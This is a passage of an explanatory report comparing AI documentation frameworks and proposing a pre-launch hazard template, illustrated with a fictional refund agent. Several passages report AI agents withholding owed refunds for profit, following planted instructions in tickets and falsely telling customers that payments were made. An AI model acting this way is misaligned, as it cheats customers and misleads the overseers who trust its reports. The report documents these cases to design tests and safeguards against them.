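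A profile could close this gap. Anyone may write one, and it can add fields to the basic template or make optional fields compulsory, as long as it doesn't contradict the template. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, which a profile for pictures of stars wouldn't need. An association of recruiters could require its members to list the models they rejected and to compare the applicants they expect with the people in their data. Companies might refuse to publish those answers, but they could use the profile internally.

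NIST leaves organisations to settle several trade-offs for themselves:

- Details that help a customer judge a model may also reveal private information or trade secrets, or help an attacker.
- A longer document gives more information but is harder to understand and takes more work to write and maintain.
- The more a document contains, the harder it is to keep up to date.
- Documenting throughout development gives better results but adds to everyone's workload.

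Separate versions for different readers would ease the problems of secrecy and length, though somebody then has to maintain them all.

### The EU AI Act's technical documentation

The EU's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so the logistics company's tool would almost certainly count if the company used it in the EU. Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to write the documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance enough information to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

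The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to document the system's intended purpose, where the data came from, how they selected and labelled it, and how accurate the system is for particular groups. The person responsible must sign and date the test reports. Providers must also state what the system is designed to optimise for and describe the key design choices "including the rationale and assumptions made", with any assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used.

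For the care-management algorithm, this would have put the target and the goal in the same file. The Act's rules on data go a little further. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes a passage that covers assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For the hiring tool, one such assumption is that a manager's rating measures how well someone does the job.

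Annex IV also requires the provider to describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, as well as sources of discrimination, all in view of the system's intended purpose. Unlike in NIST's profiles, this requirement applies whether or not anyone has already been harmed.

Even so, Annex IV doesn't mention rejected options. The logistics company could truthfully write that its tool uses career gaps because they make it more accurate, and that would be a complete rationale. It wouldn't have to add that a version it built without career gaps was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate. The provider must explain trade-off decisions, but only those about the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act. An assessor could ask about alternatives, but by then the tool would be finished.

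The deadline has the same weakness, because a provider can meet it by writing everything just before launch. The Act separately requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, and Annex IV requires a description of how they do so. A provider that first thought about risks in the final week would therefore break the law even if its file looked complete. An assessor would need earlier drafts or other dated records to detect this, but Annex IV requires dates only on the test reports.

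None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation will apply from 2 August 2028. A lack of technical standards partly caused the delay.

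A stand-alone system put on the market before December 2027 will fall under the rules only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. If the logistics company launched its tool in November 2027 and made no substantial changes to it, the company might never have to write the file. Because of the delay, nobody can yet study whether these files lead companies to change their designs.

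Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide and the assessment bodies must accept. The amendment extends this option to a new category of firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. That will cover many developers, so it matters whether the simplified form keeps the question about the reasons for design choices. That question would be easy to cut because it takes thought to answer and can't be answered by ticking a box.

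The amendment may help teams that lack the data to check for a risk to a particular group, a problem that came up in interviews by Rismani and colleagues. According to Orrick, it gives more developers a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. It doesn't require anyone to look for bias, and developers may use sensitive data this way only where strictly necessary and after considering other data.

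### The EU's form for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's intended uses, its architecture, the origin and selection of its data, and the energy used in training. Developers also explain how and why they made the key design decisions in training but, as under Annex IV, do not have to list alternatives.

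Most of the answers on the form go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build on the model receive a smaller set, which doesn't include the reasons for design decisions. If the logistics company built its tool on another company's language model, it could find out what the model was intended for, but not why the supplier trained it to optimise one thing instead of another. The form covers measures to detect bias in the data but has no general field for hazards. The code deals with the most severe risks in a separate chapter, which applies only to the most capable models.

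### Forms that start from the people affected

Impact assessments begin with a system's effects on people. Microsoft published its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template in 2022 and told its teams to complete it early, typically while they were still defining the product, then update it at least once a year. For every intended use, a team lists the people affected, how they could benefit or be harmed, and what would happen if the system failed or was misused. The team also describes the data it needs, given the intended uses, the people affected and the places where the system will run, and judges whether existing datasets are suitable. A team that answered this properly would notice that the data included few returners. The template has no field for models the team considered and rejected.

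ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on how to carry out an AI system impact assessment and when to repeat it. It covers intended uses and foreseeable misuse, the data and models involved, and the likely benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, and it includes a sample template. Its headings are general because it applies to any kind of AI system, so an organisation still has to turn them into questions about its own product.

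Use case cards, first proposed by researchers in 2023, are narrower. They use a diagram from software engineering that shows who does what with a system. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) describe them as a way to document intended purpose and stakeholders for the AI Act, but consider them too coarse to explain how a system works. That coarseness could make them useful during framing, because a team can fill one in before it has data or a model.

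California's laws mainly require disclosure. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and how it serves the system's purpose. Senate Bill 53, which took effect the same day, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. They must state a new model's intended uses and restrictions when they release it, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Neither law would cover a small model that sorts job applications, and unfairly rejecting an applicant would not count as a catastrophic risk.

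### Trying out the TechOps templates

Lucaj and colleagues wanted something more complete than use case cards or datasheets, so they wrote three linked templates, for data, models and applications, with sections that match Annex IV. The application document refers to the documents for its model and data, so that each team describes only its own work. Developers who reuse a dataset or model can add an entry under "known usages". The researchers recommend that organisations leave each version of a document unchanged, so that anyone can check what it contained on a given date.

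Lucaj and colleagues tried each template on a real case. They used the data template to describe a set of skin-tone labels for photographs of an online retailer's customers, who were mostly light-skinned. The retailer was developing a tool to estimate body measurements and recommend clothing sizes. They used the model template to describe a neural network that finds a person's outline in such photographs. The network performed well regardless of gender and skin tone but less well for some body shapes. The errors were small, below those a trained person makes with a tape measure, but Lucaj and colleagues warn that they could grow as they pass through the rest of the system. A developer who read this would know to test the finished tool on people of different shapes.

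The third case was a system that uses video and sensors to detect dangers on construction sites, such as workers without protective equipment. Lucaj and colleagues say that documenting it gave "critical visibility" into its limitations and risks, but they don't identify any hazard found this way.

The first two examples show that the templates can communicate a known hazard clearly. They don't show that filling in the templates uncovered a hazard, because the retailer had already run a fairness evaluation and created the skin-tone labels for it. The researchers also didn't compare the templates with another form or with using no form.

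They did interview 15 people about the templates, mostly researchers and developers in industry, with two legal scholars. Several found the templates easier to follow than datasheets, whose questions seemed abstract to them. People from law and project management liked having the legal requirements translated into specific tasks. The complaints were more revealing:

- Eight people worried about entering the same information in several documents, which would then be hard to keep consistent. The researchers responded by colour-coding the parts of the application template that a team can copy from the other two.
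- Seven thought that templates covering everything would overwhelm somebody responsible for one task. Developers said that in practice they would mainly record what their software could log automatically.
- Many didn't know what the AI Act required them to document. Lucaj and colleagues list 13 of the 15 under this heading.
- Two didn't see why anyone would want their training settings. The researchers explained that these can affect whether a model memorises biased patterns.
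- One found it hard to predict inappropriate uses. The researchers kept the question and added examples.
- Two were unsure how to document enough without giving away intellectual property.

Automatic logging would work very well for training settings, but software can't log why the logistics company chose managers' ratings as its target. If developers record mainly what software can log automatically, the reasons for their choices are likely to be missing, however good the template is.

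The advice on intellectual property creates a similar difficulty. Lucaj and colleagues suggest describing a model's type and architecture while withholding business-critical information, such as its fine-tuning strategy or optimisation methods. That's sensible in a document for outsiders, but internal reviewers need those details before launch because hazards can come from what the developers optimised for, as they did with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings.

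### The gaps they share

The table compares these forms with datasheets and model cards, the two best-known templates.

| Form | Purpose | Data | Choice of model | When, and for whom | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Why the dataset exists | In detail | Not covered | From before collection; creators and users of the data | Possible effects on people |
| Model cards | Intended and excluded uses | In brief | Finished model only | Usually at release; people choosing a model | Ethical considerations |
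| Microsoft's template | Each use and who it affects | Needs and suitability | Little | Early, then updates; Microsoft's own teams | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Uses and foreseeable misuse | Content and quality | Models in use | Throughout; mainly the organisation itself | Yes |
| Use case cards | Uses and stakeholders | Not covered | Not covered | Suited to framing; developers and regulators | Level of legal risk |
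| TechOps | Uses in and out of scope | In detail | Architecture, training and fairness trade-offs | Throughout; staff, auditors and regulators | Yes |
| NIST default profiles | Recommended | Required for datasets | Design recommended | No deadline; the public | Mainly after published harm |
| EU Annex IV | Required | Required where relevant | Key choices and reasons | Before sale or use; authorities | Yes |
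| EU form for general-purpose models | Intended uses | Origin and selection | Key training decisions and reasons | By release; authorities, and customers in part | Bias in the data |
| California's two laws | Intended uses | Public summary | Not covered | By release; the public | Catastrophic risks only |

The forms cover purpose and data fairly well, though the cards developers publish often have large gaps. The forms cover the choice of model much less thoroughly. Only the two EU documents clearly require reasons for design decisions, and none of the EU, NIST or TechOps documents has a field for rejected models and the reasons for rejecting them. This is probably because most of these forms exist to inform outsiders, who have little use for a description of a model they can't buy. But such a field may be the most useful one for a team deciding what to build.

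Timing makes the gap worse. The forms that teams complete earliest, such as use case cards and Microsoft's template, mainly cover people and purpose. The forms with the most questions about the model's design are often due at release, after training has finished. TechOps is an exception because its templates are used throughout development, but its users' comments suggest that developers would struggle to keep all three documents current.

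Splitting the documentation into parts also makes it easy to overlook a hazard that involves more than one part, such as the shortage of returners in the hiring tool's data. Lucaj and colleagues designed their data template so that somebody can complete it without knowing every system that will use the data, and NIST also separates datasets from models. Separate documents avoid much repetition, but somebody still has to read them together, and most forms don't assign that job to anyone. Lucaj and colleagues recommend that people from different disciplines meet at each stage to review the templates. These meetings would help if the group compared the documents instead of approving them one by one.

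Including a question about hazards on a form doesn't necessarily help a team find them. "What are the foreseeable risks?" is much less helpful than the questions in an FMEA or STPA. NIST's risk fields have space for known risks that remain, but not for the name of the person who accepted them or a date for reconsidering that decision.

### Short standard forms or detailed ones

The case for short forms is mostly practical. A busy team is more likely to finish a short form and to correct it when something changes. If everyone uses the same fields, customers can compare products and software can search the documents. Amironesei and Dunietz say that many people they consulted, especially in industry, expected a common standard to reduce the time and expertise that documentation takes. Some TechOps users feared being overwhelmed by the templates, even though the templates' creators had consulted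 users throughout.

Lucaj and colleagues argue the opposite, that many existing templates sacrificed technical depth for simplicity, and that nobody can check a system against the law without knowing how its developers built and tested it. They admit that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and may not be sustainable. To reduce the burden, they divide the work between teams and display the documents on a website where readers can start with an overview and open the parts they need.

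Detail also matters because many hazards depend on something small. In the pneumonia dataset, zeros meant "normal" heart rates, and a summary of the data would probably not have mentioned this. A short form would have been more useful to the hospital's managers, but a developer about to train a model needed the long one.

A template's questions may matter more than its length. A team could complete every entry in NIST's long default model profile without explaining what else it might have built, though one extra question would fix that. A one-page form could have fields for the target, the people most likely to be missing from the data, and the best option the team turned down. That form would be poor proof of compliance with the AI Act, but it would probably have exposed the problem with returners while the company could still drop career gaps from the model.

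A team could combine the two kinds of form by answering a few searching questions during framing, adding technical detail as it builds the system, and extracting a standard public document at the end. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend something close to this, and it puts the effort where it can still affect the design. The drawback is that a team facing a launch date is tempted to start with the document that somebody outside the company is waiting for.

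## A template for finding hazards, with a completed example

The template below is for a team's own use before launch. It has 19 fields in three records, and a page for comparing the records and looking for mismatches. Nobody has tested it as a whole, so the tables give the basis for each field. The basis is "Finding" if the fact mattered in a study or a real failure, and "Judgement" if the field seems sensible but has no such case behind it. Even a finding doesn't prove that writing the fact down makes a system safer.

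### The three records

| Purpose field | What the team writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should happen, and for whom, if the system works | Finding: hospitals wanted to find patients in need, but the care-management algorithm predicted costs |
| Decision affected | What people will do differently because of the output, and who can overrule it | Finding: the pneumonia model could have ended the care that kept asthma patients alive |
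| Users | Who operates the system and what they know about it | Judgement |
| People affected | Everyone who could gain or lose, including people who never use it | Finding: Farsight's examples of affected people helped its users think of more harms |
| Conditions of use | Where and how often it runs, and who checked each assumption | Finding: the security exercises had an internet connection nobody had checked for |
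| Excluded uses | Uses the team rules out, likely misuse, and what prevents them | Judgement |
| Proxy | What the system predicts or optimises, and a person for whom this differs from the goal | Finding: Black patients needed more care than their costs suggested |

The last entry should describe a particular kind of person, because an entry like "The proxy may be imperfect" is true of every proxy and gives the team nothing to look for.

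| Data field | What the team writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the data came from, when, and how someone selected them | Finding: engineers in Boyd's experiment began to wonder about bias when they read this |
| Consent | What people agreed to | Finding: other engineers in the same experiment objected to the lack of consent |
| Coverage | Counts for each group and condition that matters in use | Finding: 109 images of one darker skin type were too few to measure performance |
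| Labelling | Who decided the right answers, and under what pressure | Judgement |
| Known gaps | Who could never have entered the data | Finding: the coeliac data left out patients whom doctors had not tested |
| Difference from expected use | What will be more common, rarer or new after launch | Finding: asthma patients in the data had already received intensive care |

Coverage has to be in numbers, such as "240 out of 12,000" rather than "some late complaints", so that the team can compare it with the share it expects after launch. If the team doesn't know a number, it writes "unknown" and names someone to find out.

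| Model-space field | What the team writes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | At least one model people can read, and one option without AI | Finding: readable rules revealed the asthma problem |
| Objective | What training or instructions reward | Finding: a reward for thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic |
| Inputs | Everything the system can read | Finding: the biases of AI scorers changed when they saw CVs as well as cover letters |
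| Tools and permissions | What it can do, and what it can do without approval | Judgement |
| Reasons for rejection | Why the team turned down each option, and what it would have cost | Judgement |
| Differences between good candidates | Cases on which the best options disagree, and whose cases they are | Finding: language models with almost equal accuracy differed in how far they followed gender stereotypes |

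Candidates can also differ in how much work they get done. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 41 tasks in a simulated company, such as replying to support tickets, and ran each task three times. It counted violations, including false statements and leaks of confidential data. The four models with the lowest violation rates committed violations in 22% to 24% of the runs they answered, too close together to rank. But of those four, GPT-6 Astra did the task correctly in 88 of its 123 runs, and Nova Pro in only 30. A team that compared only violations could easily choose Nova Pro.

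### The comparison page

The team then puts the records side by side and answers six questions.

| What to compare | Question |
|---|---|
| Goal and objective | Who could do well on one and badly on the other? |
| Conditions of use and coverage | Who will be common after launch but is rare in the data? |
| Decision affected and source | Will the system change something that shaped the data? |
| Goal, inputs and permissions | What could the team take away and still reach the goal? |
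| Inputs and coverage | Which input matters most for people with the fewest examples? |
| Good candidates and people affected | On whose cases do the best options disagree? |

The team records every mismatch as a hazard entry. The entry starts with a state of the system, such as "the agent copies wrong decisions about faulty goods". The team then adds the harm, the evidence, an owner, a test, the required change and a deadline. The owner needs the authority to make the change, which the people who raise concerns often lack. The team sets the test's pass mark before running it. The deadline is the last day the decision behind the hazard is still easy to reverse, which may be months before launch.

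An entry closes when the owner has made the change and the system passes the test. Otherwise, a named person has to accept the hazard in writing, with a reason and a date for reconsidering it. The team discusses the most severe entries first, even if they seem unlikely.

### Timing and ownership

Before anyone collects data, the people who set the goal, know the data and will build the system meet and answer eight questions on one page:

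- What should happen, and for whom, if the system works?
- What will the system predict or optimise, and who could lose out because that differs from the goal?
- Which decisions will change, and who can overrule them?
- How many people will it affect each month?
- Which of them will be rare or missing in the data?
- What will it be able to do without a person's approval?
- What is the simplest alternative, including one without AI, and why not use it?
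- Who can stop the launch?

Teams expand this page into the full records. The people who do each piece of work write the entry on it, and one coordinator arranges the comparison meetings. In their case studies, Rismani and colleagues often found that one team had built a model on data another team had collected earlier, with no channel for reporting problems back. Someone who knows how the data was collected should therefore attend the meetings, even if that person now works on something else.

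The team repeats the comparison whenever it adds a data source, changes the objective, switches models or versions, grants a new permission or opens the system to a new group of people. It needs to reconsider only the questions that the change affects, and it keeps the old version of the document. These triggers are easier to enforce than a request to "keep the document up to date" because most of these changes leave a record in the software or in a contract.

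The person who can stop the launch should not have a bonus that depends on launching on time. The launch can't go ahead until this person signs the comparison page. If silence counted as approval, a busy manager could let a hazard through by not opening the file. The rest of the team also needs a reason to take part. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that organisations set aside time and money for documentation and count it in performance reviews and pay.

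### A refund agent

Retailers can already buy software of the kind in this example. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers new tools for customer-service departments that Amazon's cloud business announced on 30 November 2026. The retailer here, a British online department store, is fictional, as are all its figures. It wants a language-model agent to handle refund requests in its web chat from November. Its team starts work in July and fills in the records as follows.

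| Field | First entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Customers get the refund, repair or replacement they are owed within a day, and nobody gets one by cheating |
| Decision affected | The agent pays, refuses or passes the request to staff; a refusal stands unless the customer objects |
| Users | Customers, some of them dishonest, and 25 refund staff |
| People affected | Also people who received the goods as gifts, and honest customers who look suspicious |
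| Conditions of use | 20,000 requests a month, 30% of them outside staff hours; the shop will sell kitchen appliances from October |
| Excluded uses | Injuries caused by products, and disputes with banks |
| Proxy | Share of requests closed without staff; a customer who is owed money but gives up counts as a success |
| Source | 12,000 chats from January to June: 10,000 as examples for the agent to look up, 2,000 for tests |
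| Consent | Customers agreed to staff training; the notice did not mention AI |
| Coverage | 240 chats (2%) about faults reported after 30 days; 1,500 (12.5%) from customers who buy extended clothing sizes |
| Labelling | Staff decisions, made under a five-minute target |
| Known gaps | Phone calls, letters and customers who gave up |
| Difference from expected use | No kitchen appliances and no Christmas returns; late faults should rise to 6% |
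| Options considered | A web form; an agent that drafts replies for staff; an agent that decides, with or without a customer risk score |
| Objective | "Close as many requests as possible without staff and keep refund costs low" |
| Inputs | Chat, photographs, order history, risk score and staff notes |
| Tools and permissions | Nine tools; refunds of up to £200 without approval, even if the customer keeps the item |
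| Reasons for rejection | The form didn't suit 40% of requests; drafting saved too little time; leaving out the score lost eight correct answers in 2,000 |
| Differences between good candidates | The versions with and without the score disagree on 110 of the 2,000 test cases, 44 of them from customers who buy extended sizes |

Nine tools is a modest number compared with the 15 given to the retail agent in *τ²-bench*, a test for customer-service agents. That agent also has a policy of 1,158 words, according to *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026). The template for an agent with that many tools needs a separate line for each, because permission to look up an order and permission to pay money carry very different hazards.

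Some entries, such as the one on consent, reveal a problem without any comparison. Before anyone copies the chats, the retailer's data-protection officer has to decide whether the team may use them.

### What the comparison exposed

The one-page version revealed two hazards before the team had any data. The retailer wanted customers to get what they were owed, but it planned to tell the agent to close requests and keep costs low. An agent could do both by refusing people who were entitled to money but unlikely to argue.

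Agents have behaved like this in simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that lets AI models manage businesses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, whose goal was to make more money than rival vending-machine operators, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar but never paid, because "every dollar matters". Neither result shows how often a refund agent with ordinary instructions would do this, but both are good reasons to leave costs out of them.

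The team removed that part of the objective and changed its measure of success. An adviser now judges a random sample of closed requests without seeing what the agent decided. The new measure can change which version looks best. Suppose one version closes 80% of requests and gets 85% of those right, so it correctly closes 68% of all requests. A more cautious version closes only 74% but gets 95% of those right, so it correctly closes about 70%.

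The other early hazard was that the agent could pay out £200 because of a message or a photograph. When Fortune staff tried to break a purchasing agent, one editor used Claude to produce a fake letter on hotel letterhead (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic employees talked an AI shopkeeper in their office into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In one task from Sadon and colleagues' benchmark, a customer's comment on a ticket claimed the company had already approved a 20% credit, but the staff's record showed it had refused one. Models followed planted text of this general kind in 266 of 2,304 runs.

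If one request in a hundred were fraudulent and the agent paid £200 each time, the retailer would lose £40,000 a month. The team lowered the limit to £50 when the customer keeps the item, which cuts the maximum loss from such claims to £10,000. It also put ordinary software between the agent and the payment system to check the order, the amount and any earlier refund. The software accepts a staff approval only from a field that customers can't edit. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a similar check, which stopped an agent from cancelling an airline booking against the airline's rules.

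The data record exposed a third hazard. In the UK, customers can usually return faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days. After that, they are usually entitled to a repair or replacement first. The retailer also gives people 30 days to return things they simply don't want, and staff in a hurry had confused the two rules. A senior adviser rechecked 100 of the 240 decisions on late faults and found that staff had wrongly turned away 35 customers. The agent would have used these decisions as examples, and the test would have scored the same mistakes as correct.

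The problem was about to grow because kitchen appliances were coming, which the buying department knew but the chat team did not. Late faults would rise from 2% of requests to 6%, or 1,200 a month. Only about 40 of the 2,000 test cases involved late faults, so if the agent got 10% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. The team therefore removed late-fault cases from the agent's examples and sent all late faults to staff. It also asked the adviser to write 400 new test cases, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, advises companies to check that refund agents apply different time limits correctly.

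The fourth hazard came from the risk score, which flags anyone who returns more than 30% of their purchases. Customers who buy extended clothing sizes return more because those sizes vary between brands. They made up about 250 of the 2,000 test cases, and adding the score changed the decision in 44 of them, or 18%. For everyone else, it changed about 4% of decisions. The score's apparent benefit was also doubtful. The staff whose decisions served as the right answers had seen the score too, so the eight extra matches may only mean that it influenced the agent and the staff in the same way.

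Removing the score would not be enough if the agent could learn the same rule from experience. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with long-term memory, includes a scenario in which an agent reads a forum post about dishonest customers and starts refusing refunds to anyone with a return rate above 15%. The team therefore also decided not to let the agent remember earlier customers.

Staff notes also created a privacy problem. In a conversation in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent planned to keep a customer's internal flags confidential but then told the customer that the profile showed concerns about past refund behaviour. The retailer's team removed its AI system's access to the notes and the score instead of instructing the system to keep the notes secret. The fraud department still uses both, and a person there reviews suspicious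 accounts.

The finished comparison page looks like this:

| | Wrongful refusals | False evidence | Late faults | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields that exposed it | Goal, proxy, objective | Users, permissions | Conditions of use, coverage, labelling | People affected, inputs, differences between candidates |
| Harm | Customers lose money they are owed | The retailer pays false claims | Customers with broken goods get no remedy | The agent refuses and accuses honest customers |
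| Evidence | Vending-machine simulations | A forged letter and planted messages in other tests | 35 of 100 rechecked decisions were wrong | 44 of 110 disagreements involved extended sizes |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of payments | Senior adviser | Fraud manager |
| Test | Adviser judges 300 closed requests; no more than 5% wrong | 200 chats with false claims; no payment above the limit | 400 new cases; all reach staff | Requests that differ only in clothing size get the same decision |
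| Required change | New instructions and measure of success | £50 limit and separate payment check | Staff handle late faults | Remove score, notes and memory |
| Deadline | 7 August, before anyone writes the instructions | 11 September, before the agent connects to payments | 31 July, before data collection ends | 28 August, before the team settles the design |

The team repeated the comparison after agreeing these changes and found that staff would receive up to 1,800 extra requests a month, made up of 1,200 late faults and an estimated 600 claims above the new £50 limit. At ten minutes each, that is 300 hours of work, or about two full-time jobs. Without two more people, customers with broken kettles would wait in a queue, so the retailer kept two more staff than it had planned.

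A long queue could also break the law if the retailer were large enough and sold to people in California. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that a new law will apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), they must make a good-faith effort during business hours to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes if they ask for one, or to offer an appointment within one business day. The conditions-of-use entry shows how many requests arrive when no staff are working, so the team could estimate how many appointments it would need.

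### The hazard the template missed

The new payment check will sometimes block a refund that the agent tries to pay. None of the 19 fields covers what the agent then tells the customer. If the agent writes that the money is on its way, the customer may wait weeks before complaining, and by then the deadline for returning the item may have passed.

The team had no particular reason to expect this. The entry on permissions was accurate, the check worked, and the agent received a clear message whenever a payment failed. But the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues suggests that language models often handle such failures badly. In most of its tasks, the software blocked every change and returned a message to the model that nothing had changed. Even so, false claims about actions or records were the most common violation. They occurred in 290 runs, about one in eight, and all 19 models made at least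 one.

In October, the team tested for the problem directly by running 500 simulated chats in which the check refused the payment and comparing the agent's last message with the payment log. In 45 of them (9%), the agent told the customer that it had paid. The team also ran 500 matching chats in which the payment went through, because otherwise an agent could pass the test by never confirming a payment. Sadon and colleagues use similar pairs, which they call safe twins, for several of their tasks.

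The team changed the design so that the payment system sends the confirmation, and the agent can only repeat the status it shows. In another 500 chats with refused payments, the agent made no false claims. This doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the rate were p, the chance of seeing no false claims in 500 chats would be

(1 − p)^500

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the team can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.6%. With 400 refused payments a month, there could still be two or three false confirmations. A small program therefore compares messages with the payment log every night.

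The team could now add a question to the template about what the system tells people when a tool fails. That would catch this hazard next time, but not hazards nobody has thought of, so the retailer still needs to run simulated chats early enough to change the design. This time it ran them in October and could fix the problem easily. If the chats had shown that the agent couldn't follow the returns policy at all, the retailer would probably have missed its launch date.

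### A version for general-purpose models

The company that supplies the language model can't complete this purpose record, because its customers choose the goals. It can replace the record with three lists: the uses it can foresee, the model's capabilities, and the conditions for access. It then looks for hazardous combinations across the lists.

| Foreseeable use | Capability | Access conditions | Hazard to examine |
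|---|---|---|---|
| Handling refunds | Reads messages and operates other software | Businesses connect their own tools | The model obeys instructions that a customer has hidden in a document |
| Writing letters | Imitates official documents | Anyone with a free account | The model helps people forge evidence for claims |
| Personal advice | Holds long, friendly conversations | Anyone, at any hour | The model encourages someone to stop taking medication |
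| Running on a customer's own computers | Everything the model can do | Anyone can download and alter it | Users remove the safeguards, and the supplier can't withdraw the model |

A supplier can't analyse thousands of uses in detail, but it could start with perhaps the 20 most common and the 10 it considers most dangerous. Each needs a narrow description, such as "decides refund requests of up to £50". The supplier would compare the list with a sample of actual use every three months, because an unplanned use can quickly become important, as OpenAI found with personal advice.

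The data record stays much the same, but the supplier describes coverage separately for each use on the list. The record of the model space has to include ways of releasing the model as well as ways of training it. For example, the supplier could release the model without letting it operate other software, or offer it first to a few businesses. The person who can stop the launch then has options besides full approval and cancellation, which should make it easier to act on a serious but limited concern.

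Access also determines the deadlines. The supplier can still add a safeguard after release if customers use the model on the supplier's computers, but if people can download the model, every hazard that depends on access has a deadline before release day. The supplier also goes through the uses and access conditions again when a test shows that the model can do something new.

The retailer still completes the ordinary template for its refund agent. It can ask which uses the supplier has tested and which failures the supplier knows about, and treat the rest as unknown. It can't leave the whole job to the supplier, because the Competition and Markets Authority holds a business responsible for its AI agent even if another company designed it.

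### Cost, box-ticking, confidentiality and liability

Documenting the refund agent would take roughly 100 hours: 6 for the one-page version, 24 for the records, 18 for three comparison meetings and 52 for the tests. That is a lot for a small tool, so a team should be able to stop after one page if the system can't act without approval, a mistake would be easy to correct, and nobody has found a serious mismatch. Software can fill in settings and dates, but people should write the goal, the proxy and the reasons for rejecting an option.

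Box-ticking is harder to prevent. To discourage it, the template requires a count or a description of a particular person in several fields, a reason for any "not applicable", and a reader from another department. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that organisations regularly assess whether their documentation is achieving its objectives. A company using this template could count the hazards each field exposed in a year and the design changes that followed, then rewrite or drop the fields that exposed none. It should be slower to drop fields about rare but severe harm.

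Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation work can copy sensitive data into places with weaker access controls, and that assembling facts about a dataset can let staff identify people in it. The records should therefore contain counts and links, never copies of customers' chats, and should replace very small counts with "fewer than 10". Only people who need the comparison page should have access to it, since others could use its description of how to trick the refund agent. If the company publishes anything, it can write a separate version with the goal, the excluded uses and the remaining limitations.

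Lawyers may worry that a list of hazards will later prove that the company knew about them, and the template can't remove that risk. But not looking for hazards is also risky. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, a business may break the law if it doesn't take appropriate steps to train its agents or to check that its supplier has done so. It could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law.

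Some of the template's rules should also help the company defend itself. Staff write what they observed, such as "35 of 100 decisions were wrong", and leave legal conclusions to the lawyers. A lawyer attends the comparison meetings so that legal advice comes before a decision and nobody has to tone down the record afterwards. Every entry must be closed by launch, with either a completed change or a signed reason for accepting the hazard. A company that accepts serious hazards to launch on time would gain nothing from these rules, and may well prefer to keep no written record.
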